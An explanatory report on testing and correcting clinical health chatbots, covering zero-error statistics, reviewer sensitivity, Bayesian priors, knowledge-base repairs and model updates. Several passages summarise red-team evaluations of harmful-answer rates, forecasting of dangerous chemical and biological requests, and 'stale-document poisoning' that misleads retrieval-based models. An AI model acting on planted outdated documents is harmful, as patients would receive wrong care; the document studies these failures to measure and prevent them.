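A source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then look at an AI system's answer and its sources, and revise their own if they wished. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor had been right and the system was wrong, doctors who saw no support for the system's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while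 those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found an answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, an outdated manual in a knowledge base would create the same problem by providing a passage that backs a wrong answer.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before or alongside the AI's. In a pilot, clinicians could write down the dose or the urgency before opening the chatbot's answer. This takes longer, so a team might require it only for questions about doses and possible emergencies.

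Shorter sessions should reduce fatigue, but the evidence for them is indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct assessment after wrong AI advice in about 7% of cases, with or without time pressure, though time pressure seemed to make their errors larger. Short sessions are also hard to fit into a clinician's week. In one simulation reported in the review *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, 200 chatbot answers would take 15 hours. Giving each reviewer the answers in a different random order adds no work, and it keeps tired reviewers from all missing the same errors at the end of the list.

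The scoring form can also discourage reviewers from reporting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many review forms let a clinician pass an answer with one click but require a written explanation to fail it. This gives a tired reviewer with 40 answers left a reason to let a doubtful one through. A better form makes flagging an answer as quick as passing it and collects the explanation later.

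## What a clean sample says about rare errors

If careful reviewers read 100 answers and find no serious error, the chatbot may never make one, or it may make one in every 200 answers. At that rate, 61% of samples this size would still contain none. A short calculation, long familiar to surgeons and vets, shows which error rates a clean sample makes unlikely and which remain plausible. Its simplest form assumes that reviewers notice every error and that the answers are independent, so a pilot team has to correct the result afterwards.

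### The rule of three

If a chatbot makes serious errors at a rate *p*, each answer has a probability of 1 − *p* of being free of them. For *n* independent answers, the probability that all are free of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one error. About 90% of the time, the reviewers would have no error to find.

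The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The paper gives it for samples of more than 30.

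| Clean answers | Chance of containing an error of 1 in 100 | Of 1 in 1,000 | Of 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit (3/*n*) | Errors a month at that limit, with 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 45% | 5.7% | 0.6% | 5.1% | About 2,500 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1,500 |
| 374 | 98% | 31% | 3.7% | 0.8% | About 400 |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 0.01% | 5 |

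ASHABot's staff pilot, which was not clean, had 374 questions. A sample of that size would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 questions.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many clean answers it takes to rule out a given rate of harmful answers in tests that try to provoke them from AI models. The number is 299 for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Clinicians in one simulation needed 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, 2,995 answers would take about 225 hours, and 29,956 would take more than a working year. Kaur still sees value in small tests. A pilot with 300 clean answers is good evidence against an error that affects one answer in 100, and many pilots could review that many.

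The last column of the table shows upper limits after a clean sample, not estimates of what will happen. A true rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 50 serious errors a month for a service that receives 50,000 questions a month, roughly as many as Noora Health's nurses receive. At the same rate, ASHABot would have made one or two serious errors in its 107-day field study, in which it answered 1,348 clinical questions by itself. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave well throughout a small trial and still fail regularly once it handles far more requests.

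If reviewers find one serious error instead of none, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. A release rule that allows one serious error in 200 answers could let through a chatbot whose true rate is about 2.35%, or nearly 1,200 serious errors at 50,000 questions a month.

### Two limits for the same 59 answers

The experts who reviewed the maternal health chatbot found no safety issues in 59 answers. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 5.1% on the rate of such issues, while Jha and colleagues report 6.1%. Both figures are correct because they use different confidence levels.

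An ordinary 95% interval is two-sided, allowing a 2.5% chance that the true rate lies above it and a 2.5% chance that it lies below. When the count is zero, the true rate can't lie below the interval, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the calculation above raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 3.7/*n*. For 59 answers, the exact limit is 6.1%.

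Jha and colleagues used the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small samples. With no errors its upper limit simplifies to

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. This gives 3.84 / 62.84, again 6.1%. A team can use either convention if it names the one it chose. The choice matters much less than the corrections for missed errors and related questions.

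### Correcting for missed errors

Vets have a similar problem when they test a sample of cattle to show that a region is free of an infection, since the test misses some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, give the formula. An error comes to light only if the answer is wrong and the reviewer notices, which has a probability of *p* × *s*, where *s* is the reviewer's sensitivity. The chance of finding at least one error becomes

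1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

and the upper limit becomes 3/(*ns*). With a sensitivity of 60%, 100 clean answers give a limit of 5% instead of 3%. If reviewers notice only a quarter of missed emergencies, as the doctors did with the diabetic child, the limit for that kind of error is 12%. For an outdated dose that every reviewer believes is correct, *s* is zero and there is no limit at all.

A test with 20 planted errors can leave sensitivity uncertain, with a plausible range of 48% to 85%. That puts the upper limit on the error rate after 100 clean answers between 3.5% and 6.3%. A cautious team would use 6.3%.

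The formula also assumes that no false alarms remain. Meletis and colleagues justify this assumption for cattle on the grounds that vets investigate every positive result until they confirm or dismiss it. In a pilot, a senior clinician can do the same by checking each flagged answer against the guideline.

### Correcting for related questions

Suppose a team picks 20 topics and writes five questions on each. The five answers about iron syrup will probably all be right if the passage on it gives the correct dose and all wrong if it doesn't, so the fifth answer adds much less information than the first.

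The usual correction divides *n* by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of questions per topic and *r* is the correlation between answers on the same topic. If *r* is 0, the design effect is 1 and the sample size needs no adjustment. If *r* is 1, the design effect is *m*, which is 5 in this example, so 100 answers count as only 20 independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so they count as about 33.

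| Correction to 100 clean answers | Equivalent number of answers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3% |
| Reviewers notice 60% of errors | 60 | 5% |
| Five questions per topic, correlation 0.5 | 33 | 9% |
| Both | 20 | 15% |

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives typical correlations of 0 to 0.05 for non-communicable diseases and describes values above 0.4 as uncommon. A correlation of 0.5 is high by that standard, but answers written from the same passage may well have more in common than cows in the same herd. With 25 questions per topic, even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4. Kaur notes that the method is an approximation when the count is zero and recommends a model for grouped yes-or-no data, such as the beta-binomial. Both approaches move the limit in the same direction.

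The correction applies when the team chooses the topics first and then several questions within each. It doesn't apply to a simple random sample of individual questions from a log of real use, even if many of them are about iron, because that sample reflects how often people ask about iron. A team writing its own questions can improve its sample most easily by covering more topics with fewer questions each.

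### Same question, different answer

A language model writes a few letters or a word at a time, usually picking each one partly at random from the likely options. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. A chatbot can therefore give the right dose to one user and the wrong dose to the next, even if both type the same question and the documents haven't changed.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how consistently Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refuses harmful requests. The researchers ran each request 20 times with different random starting points and temperatures. A single run matched the majority result 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time.

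Repeating a question shows how stable the answers are, but it adds less evidence than asking a new one. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, put 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer to six AI systems, three times each, at a low temperature of 0.2. Three reviewers with expertise in oral surgery rated all 900 answers. The planned comparison needed at least 108 independent answers per system, and the team counted 150. But differences between questions explained 71% of the variation in accuracy scores. With three runs per question and a correlation of 0.71 between answers to the same question, the design effect is 2.42, so the 150 answers provided about as much evidence as 62 independent ones.

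This had little effect on the main comparison. The systems differed so much that the result held up when Vollmer and colleagues allowed for the repeated questions. A team looking for rare errors can't rely on such a large difference. If it asks 50 questions three times each and reports no errors in 150 answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on the error rate, but the limit is closer to 5% after allowing for the repeated questions.

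In a second experiment, Vollmer and colleagues ran five models with and without a search of the guideline. The reviewers could tell with 98.5% accuracy which answers had used the guideline, so the researchers gave more weight to the search records and to an automated judge. The judge found hallucinations in 42% of answers without the search and 4% with it. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, still hallucinated in one in 50 of its answers (2%) with the search. When the researchers gave it the correct section of the guideline directly, the judge found none in 50. With no hallucinations in 50 answers, the upper limit on the true rate is still 6%, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

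Sampling several answers to each prompt can also make a published count hard to interpret. Kaur describes Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which used 328 test prompts and sampled five answers to each. The report states that four prompts produced a harmful response, but not how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The missing number is the one that matters to users, because it would show how often an answer was harmful.

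If a team draws questions at random from real use and asks each one once, the rule of three already accounts for the randomness in the answers. But one good answer to a question doesn't show that everyone who asks it will get a good answer. Jones and colleagues treat each question as having its own probability of producing a bad answer. Suppose a question about iron syrup produces a wrong dose one time in 20. It would pass a single review 95% of the time and three runs in a row 86% of the time, but if 1,000 health workers asked it, about 50 would get the wrong dose. A few especially dangerous questions are therefore worth running many times. Sixty clean runs of one question limit its error rate to about 5%.

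### Estimating rates too rare to observe

Two methods try to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure. In one, Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a bad answer for each of several hundred questions, take the ten highest, and extend the trend to a much larger number of questions. In tests, they used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful for judging whether a failure is likely to appear at all, but a factor of ten either way is a wide range for planning a health service. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten questions happen to rank highest, and on future questions being of the same kind.

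Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a rare failure occurs by making it common, measuring it, and calculating back to the normal rate. Their main example is a model given extra training to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. It typically produced no insecure version in 2,000 runs, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't estimate it. The researchers then mathematically reversed the effect of the training, and continued past that point until failures were frequent. One batch of 1,024 runs contained 124 failures. They estimated the original rate from that share and from how the probability of each failure changed along the way. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with around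 1,000 checked answers.

A health chatbot's makers would struggle to use this method. It requires the model from before and after the extra training and the full list of next-word probabilities, which companies that rent out models rarely provide. It also estimates the chance of only one kind of failure, which software must be able to recognise, on prompts the tester has chosen. A reply that omits any mention of the hospital is harder to define in advance than an insecure line of code.

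### Real questions and an unchanged system

The limits calculated from 3/*n* hold only if the review questions resemble a random draw from the questions people will ask and the chatbot stays the same. Kaur shows that without some link like this between the test and real use, a clean test places no upper limit on the error rate in use. The errors might all occur in a kind of message that was absent from the test but makes up most of the traffic. Even 3,000 error-free answers to questions typed in Devanagari give little evidence about the error rate for users who write Hindi in Roman letters.

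The mix of questions can change a measured error rate many times over. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2025), six clinicians rated 90 answers to five cases of increasing ethical complexity. The paper reports critical safety issues in 2.3% of answers at the simplest level and 23.1% at the hardest. With 18 answers per level, one answer is 5.6%, so the exact figures are doubtful. Each level also had only one case. Still, a team that tested only the simplest case would have formed a very different impression of the same models.

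A clean result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Vets become less confident over time that a herd is free of infection, because one may have entered since the last test. New documents or a new model can likewise introduce new errors into a chatbot. A team cannot correct the faulty answers in its sample, ask the same questions again, and apply the rule of three to the clean result, because the questions are no longer a random sample once their answers have been fixed.

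### When a team already knows something

Critics object that the rule of three ignores everything known before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss two dyes that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on 167 patients given the new dye mentions no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's reaction rate, 12 times the old rate, even though nothing suggests that the new dye is more dangerous.

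Bayesian statistics combines earlier knowledge with the new data. The analyst first describes the plausible error rates with a prior distribution. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and carries about as much information as having already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* cases. After *n* clean cases, *b* becomes *b* + *n*, and the average estimate of the error rate is

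*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

For the new dye, Winkler and colleagues assumed an average risk equal to the old dye's and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. These assumptions give *a* = 0.042 and *b* = 27.96. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average estimate is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule's figure.

Most of that reassurance comes from the prior, which also implies about a two-in-three chance that the new dye's risk is below one in a million. A radiologist who accepted the two stated assumptions might not accept that implication.

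When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate depends heavily on the choice of prior, even among priors that statisticians call noninformative. A flat prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives almost the same limit as the rule of three. Other noninformative priors give much lower limits, some of them arbitrarily close to zero. The limits would nearly agree if the sample contained many errors.

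Winkler and colleagues also show that setting a high upper limit on an error rate isn't always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three for the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, but their Bayesian estimate was 5.3%, so overstating the test's error rate made the danger to the child look smaller. An overstated error rate could similarly keep a chatbot from people whose other sources of advice are worse.

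In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate for comparing risks when *n* trials produce no events. For 100 answers without an error, this gives 0.4%. In one of their examples, a hospital had two complications in about 500 feeding-tube insertions, then none in 125 after it changed its procedure. The formula puts the new risk at 0.32%, below the old 0.4%, and Quigley and colleagues interpret this as a reduction. But if the change had made no difference, there would still have been about a 61% chance of no complications in 125 insertions. The formula gives a reasonable single number for comparing risks, but the lower estimate is little evidence that the new procedure is safer.

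For a chatbot, an informative prior would have to be based on counts. Suppose clinicians had already reviewed 900 answers from an earlier version and found one serious error. Using that result as a prior with *a* = 1 and *b* = 899, and adding 100 new clean answers, gives an upper limit of about 0.30%, a tenth of the limit from the rule of three. The old answers alone would have given 0.33%, so the new review has barely changed the result. Relying on this limit is justified only to the extent that the old answers deserve full weight. For that, the earlier version would need to have used much the same documents and model and received similar questions in the same languages, and its reviewers would need to have been equally good at noticing errors.

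Results from other chatbots could support a prior too, but few teams publish suitable counts. The developers' confidence in their own design can't support one, because it isn't count data. A team that uses a prior should publish it with its source, and give the plain 3/*n* limit next to the Bayesian one so readers can see how much the prior changes the result.

The sample size needed can also depend on prior beliefs and on how bad each wrong decision would be. Suppose a team thinks a serious-error rate of 1 in 1,000 is as likely as 1 in 2,000, and would accept only the lower rate. One hundred clean answers shift the odds of the higher rate only from 1:1 to 0.95:1. If releasing the worse chatbot would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's method requires 9,204 clean answers. One hundred clean answers are much better at distinguishing 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, shifting even odds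 to nearly 3:1 in favour of the lower rate.

### Targeted tests

In a test on 781 real questions, the maternal health chatbot sent only four emergency messages. Experts judged all four correct, but with so few cases the exact upper limit on the share of wrong ones is 53%. Jha and colleagues also describe this result as zero false negatives, but the experts checked only the 17 questions that triggered a fixed reply, so they would have missed any emergency among the other 764.

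The same team's 150 written test cases included 90 emergencies, and the system missed 12 of the emergencies. If emergencies are as rare in real use as those four messages suggest, the team would have needed about 17,600 random questions to collect 90 emergencies. By using targeted cases, the team found a serious weakness with a small fraction of that work.

Targeted tests are also good for checking whether the chatbot makes a particular error. If the knowledge base contains an outdated dose, a pharmacist who asks about that drug may find the error on the first try, while a random sample might not include the drug. One confirmed wrong answer proves that the chatbot can make the error, however many questions it answers correctly on other subjects.

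A clean result from a targeted test is informative only if the test would probably have caught the fault. Kaur recommends checking this with a positive control, a system known to have the problem. A pilot team could switch off the emergency check in a private copy of the chatbot, or put an outdated dose back into the copy's documents, and ask it the same questions. If the copy passes too, the real chatbot's clean result is very weak evidence that the fault is absent. Kaur also warns against counting dependent questions as separate trials. A tester who asks 100 questions, each based on the last answer, has run one long trial.

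Even a well-designed targeted test doesn't give an overall error rate. The team has to multiply the miss rate, 12 in 90, by the share of real questions that involve emergencies. If that share is 0.5% and real emergencies resemble the written cases, missed emergencies would affect about 1 question in 1,500. This estimate doesn't include wrong doses in the other 99.5% of questions.

A clean result applies only to the kinds of questions tested. Suppose a chatbot correctly handles 100 poisoning questions drawn at random from real ones. By the rule of three, the team can be 95% confident that its error rate on real poisoning questions is below about 3%. If clinicians made the questions up, that bound applies only to questions like theirs. Either way, the test doesn't show how often the chatbot makes errors about vaccines or newborn fevers, because it contained no questions about them.

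## Correcting the knowledge base and testing again

When a reviewer reports a wrong answer, the team has to find the step that produced it before changing anything. To do this, they need a record of the original message or recording, the transcript and translation, the passages the search found, and the versions of the model and documents in use. Asking the question again is a poor substitute for this record because the chatbot may answer correctly the second time.

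### From a reported error to a repair

The retrieved passages are usually the best place to start when looking for the cause of a bad answer. In *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kelly, 2025), two endocrinologists in Ireland rated a chatbot's answers to 44 questions. They judged 36 appropriate, seven partly appropriate and one inappropriate. The inappropriate answer gave an outdated account of how an insulin pump differs from an artificial pancreas. None of the passages retrieved for it seemed relevant, so the model had answered from its training, and the documents needed a passage on pumps.

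Another answer confused two diabetic emergencies, although the search had found the right page. The model had misread a sentence that named the second condition only in brackets. The sentence was correct, but a clinician could still rewrite it to make it harder to misread. The endocrinologists also passed an answer on how often patients should see a doctor, but noted that it was appropriate when the document was written. A team that follows up only failed answers would not repair that document.

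Sometimes the search needs fixing rather than the documents. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, gave a chatbot a current heart guideline and asked it the same question about preventing blood clots after bypass surgery 100 times. An automated judge found that five of the answers contained claims the retrieved passages did not support. When ten other exchanges came before the question, the number rose to 40. The search was also using the earlier conversation, and it returned passages about stents instead of bypass surgery. This was only one question, and an unsupported claim can still be true, but rewriting the guideline would not have helped. Jung and colleagues recommend searching with the latest question alone, though a follow-up such as "and for the baby?" makes no sense by itself.

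Kim and colleagues tested two other repairs to the search. They removed irrelevant passages before the model read them and reworded the question before searching. Together, these changes raised GPT-4o's scores on two sets of difficult medical exam questions by 3.4% and 6.6%.

| Fault | Repair | Clinician's part | Engineer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject missing from the documents | Add a document or an approved answer | Writes or approves it | Checks that the search finds it |
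| Document wrong or outdated | Correct or retire it | Confirms the current advice | Removes every copy |
| Sources disagree | Choose one, or rank them | Decides which takes priority | Makes the search follow the ranking |
| Search misses the right passage | Change how the software splits or searches the documents | Identifies the right passage | Makes the change |
| Model adds claims or drops qualifiers | Change the instructions or the model | Reviews the new answers | Makes the change |
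| Answer depends on a patient's records, or a mistake would be too dangerous | Send the topic to a person, or use fixed text | Sets the rule and supplies the answers | Builds the handover |

Some teams usefully relax this division. Noora Health, for example, let clinicians change its triage rules themselves. Handing a topic to a person works only if that person replies, and ASHABot's nurse-midwives mostly did not.

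### CataractBot's 24 weeks of live corrections

The eye hospital in Bangalore made correction part of CataractBot's daily use. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 weeks there. Staff enrolled 550 people, of whom 154 patients and 164 attendants (usually relatives) sent 1,992 messages. Five doctors and two patient coordinators checked the bot's answers.

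The chatbot replied in about nine seconds and marked its answer as unverified. If the question was medical, the patient's surgeon then received it with the answer and judged whether the answer was "accurate and complete". The patient received a confirmation if the surgeon chose "yes", or a message to wait for a correction if the surgeon chose "no". The surgeon typed the correction, and the chatbot merged it with its first answer. Coordinators did the same for questions about schedules, insurance and other logistics. If nobody responded within three hours, the question also went to a second expert.

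Experts took an average of 160 minutes to give a verdict, so a patient could read a wrong answer and act on it well before a doctor saw it.

The experts received 1,797 answers. They approved 1,347, rejected 319 and gave no verdict on 131. Nearly half of the rejected answers were "I don't know" replies, and the most common correction was to add information the chatbot lacked. The paper puts the share of such corrections at 66% for medical answers, 30% for logistical ones and 76% overall, so these figures can't all have the same basis. In 9% of corrections, the expert asked the user to clarify the question. This often failed because the chatbot could not connect the user's reply to the earlier exchange and said "I don't know" again. In another 4%, the expert referred the user elsewhere, for example to the insurance desk.

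Of the experts' corrections, 8% of the medical ones and 2% of the logistical ones corrected facts. Many of the medical ones reflected a doctor's own preference. For example, the chatbot told a patient to continue their usual diet, but a doctor ruled out oily food because it might cause coughing and strain the eyes.

The researchers found five hallucinations in 1,992 logged messages. In one, a patient typed "Reports?" and the chatbot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports. The rate is low, but the researchers don't estimate how many other hallucinations they missed.

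A senior cataract surgeon reviewed 290 corrections, written as question-and-answer pairs, before any entered the knowledge base. The surgeon accepted 205, about half of them after editing. Most edits added information, but some removed it. For example, one doctor had written that a patient could read during recovery if comfortable with their existing glasses, and the surgeon cut the condition about glasses. The shorter answer was easier to follow, but later reviewers would be unlikely to notice that the condition was missing.

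The share of answers marked accurate and complete rose from 65.60% in the first four weeks to 84.62% in the last four, a gain of 19 percentage points. New patients kept arriving with their own questions, so the gain didn't come from repeating a fixed test. The paper also reports a 7.84% fall in "I don't know" replies. If that figure is in percentage points, the fall could explain up to two-fifths of the gain. But the same few experts judged the answers throughout, and they may have become more lenient or recognised their own wording in later answers. Having doctors rescore a shuffled, undated sample of early and late answers would have tested this.

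Sachdeva and colleagues write that the larger knowledge base reduced the experts' workload. The experts had fewer corrections to write, but they still had to read every answer, about 75 a week among the seven of them. At the same load per person, a service with 50,000 questions a month would need about 1,000 experts.

Even at that modest volume, the experts left a quarter of logistical questions unverified, compared with about 1% of medical ones. Most of the unverified logistical questions came the day before surgery, when users repeatedly asked about their own schedules. A reply about one patient's schedule could not go into the knowledge base, so answering it did not reduce later work. In 12% of the ignored cases, an expert marked the answer wrong but never supplied a correction, so the user was left waiting.

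### "10 days" or "2 weeks"

Expert corrections also put contradictions into CataractBot's knowledge base. The chatbot told a user that patients could wash their heads 10 days after surgery, and a doctor marked the answer accurate and complete. Another doctor corrected the same advice to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added that correction to the knowledge base as well. The chatbot's answers then varied between "10 days", "2 weeks" and "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting them to the interval they preferred.

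All three doctors had followed the procedure, but it involved judging each correction separately. An engineer could reduce the problem by showing the surgeon the most similar existing entries beside each proposed correction. The doctors would still have to agree on an interval, or the chatbot would have to give each patient their own surgeon's advice. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest a separate section of the knowledge base for each doctor. Patients would then get consistent advice, but the team would have to test each doctor's version.

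Reputable documents often disagree in this way. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, had a language model answer 1,115 patient questions separately from each relevant handbook in a collection of 102 from US transplant centres. Depending on the handbook, a heart transplant patient might have to wait three, six or twelve months before travelling abroad. When both handbooks in a pair covered a question, an automated judge found a clinically meaningful difference 13% of the time and a direct contradiction less than 0.1% of the time. A better search and a larger model raised the share of questions with at least one such conflict by 16 percentage points, mainly because the system found passages it had missed. Improving a chatbot's search may therefore expose disagreements that clinicians have to settle.

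Measuring how much contradictions damage answers is harder. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) gave five open models research abstracts about medicines. They report that word overlap with reference answers was 18.2% lower with abstracts that contradicted one another than with the most relevant abstracts, although the drop calculated from their published scores is about 13%. Overlap also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts, so much of the loss probably came from using less relevant text.

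The damage from outdated documents is clearer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses official recommendations that later changed. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own, but got 74 of them wrong after reading one outdated document. Two smaller models no longer gave 30% and 37% of their correct answers when the outdated document was simply present, and 66% and 75% when the instructions told them to follow it. Health chatbots that answer from documents normally give the model such an instruction.

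Putting dates on the documents helped only a little, but two large models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases if the text stated when the old advice had stopped applying. Ranking newer documents higher reduced errors by only 5 to 10 percentage points, even with accurate dates. ASHABot's instruction to prefer recent updates is therefore probably less effective than removing the old passages. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes German rheumatology chatbots whose knowledge bases contain only the latest valid guideline for each disease.

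Searching more widely can bring the problem back. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with search tools on questions about changing guidelines and found that the tools improved accuracy little or lowered it. The paper attributes this mainly to conflicting documents that the tools retrieved alongside the right guideline.

### Why scores rise after a repair

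Suppose reviewers reject 20 of 100 answers, and the team adds an approved answer for each of those questions. On a retest with the same 100 questions, the chatbot will get nearly all of them right, because the knowledge base now contains their answers. But if the additions fill only a quarter of the gaps that new users would encounter, accuracy on new questions will rise from 80% to 85%.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions adds another bias, which *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the winner's curse. If ten versions were all 90% accurate, chance would typically move each version's score on a 100-question test by about three points. The highest score would average nearly 95% if the versions' errors were independent. Versions of one chatbot tend to fail on the same questions, so the real bias would be smaller.

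Reusing a test doesn't always do much harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites research in which image-recognition systems scored 3–15% lower on new test images than on two heavily reused sets. Most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images, not from developers fitting their systems to the old ones. But those test sets contain thousands of images, and the developers did not write the test answers into their systems, whereas a pilot team does so when it adds approved answers.

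New instructions can improve results on one test but not on another. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a document-based customer service system. Software that optimises instructions raised the system's estimated accuracy by about eight points on the company's 51 questions, but not on 200 public ones. It also raised the "I don't know" rate on the company's questions from 2.1% to 7.5%. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules to a small model's prompt, and the number of answers that met the content and citation requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9.

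The reviewers also change between rounds. By the third round they know the chatbot's style and many of the questions, and they may pass an answer because it contains the correction they asked for. Tired reviewers also notice fewer errors, which raises the score even if the chatbot hasn't improved.

### A sound retest

A team can avoid most of these problems by keeping three sets of questions for different purposes.

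| Set | Contents | Use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression set | Past failures and a sample of past successes | After every change | Whether the repair worked and whether anything broke |
| Fresh questions | Real questions that the team has not used before | New ones each round | Whether the chatbot improved beyond the repaired questions |
| Held-out set | Questions that nobody making repairs has seen | Once, before release | How well the finished version performs |

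For the regression set, *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's behaviour:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of response that version *t* gives to question *x*, such as an answer, an "I don't know" or a referral to a person. If 12 of 200 questions get a different type of response after an update, *D* is 6%, and clinicians can read those 12 first, though some of the changes will be improvements. *D* doesn't count a changed dose when both versions give an answer, so the team also has to check the content of the answers. The team should also run the old version twice to see how many responses change by chance.

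The team should put the fresh questions to the old and new versions and hide from reviewers which version wrote each answer. Suppose that on 100 questions, only the new version is right 12 times and only the old version is right 3 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. If each version instead answered a different set of 100 questions, a rise of the same size, from 80 right to 89, would be weaker evidence, because chance would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

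The held-out set gives a fair estimate only once. If it exposes an error and the team corrects it, those questions join the regression set, and the next estimate needs new questions. Replacing them takes a lot of clinicians' time, so teams will be tempted to take shortcuts. One developer interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) described trying about 100 queries and settling on the instructions if the results looked good.

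Each set should include some longer conversations, because single questions would not have revealed the fault that Jung and colleagues found. Where possible, the team should test one kind of change at a time. After an earlier study, Kelly revised the instructions and the documents and adopted a newer model, so it's impossible to tell how much each change helped.

### Changes that restart the clock

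A held-out test result applies only to the combination of model, documents, instructions and users that was tested. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, which covers AI dietary advice, accepts partial retesting only when a change is isolated and cannot affect clinical decisions. New clinic opening hours would qualify. A new model, guideline, search method or group of users requires repeating every affected stage, and sometimes the whole process.

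Teams can't always choose when to change the model. Casey and colleagues, who work for the software company Verint, report that hosting companies withdraw models about every 12 months. One possible replacement answered "I don't know" less often than their old model on the company's questions (4.3% against 11.7%) but more often on the public ones (8.0% against 5.5%). A health team could also find that a new model answers more questions on one subject and fewer on another.

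Model updates are especially likely to affect behaviour that the instructions don't mention. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. A health chatbot that tells people when to see a doctor without being instructed to may stop doing so after a model update.

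The medical evidence on model updates comes mainly from public chatbots without a fixed knowledge base. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers to 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, and some changes moved away from the guidelines. Clinicians' reviews can also go out of date before they are finished. Companies had updated the chatbots tested in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) by the time physicians had rated all 888 answers.

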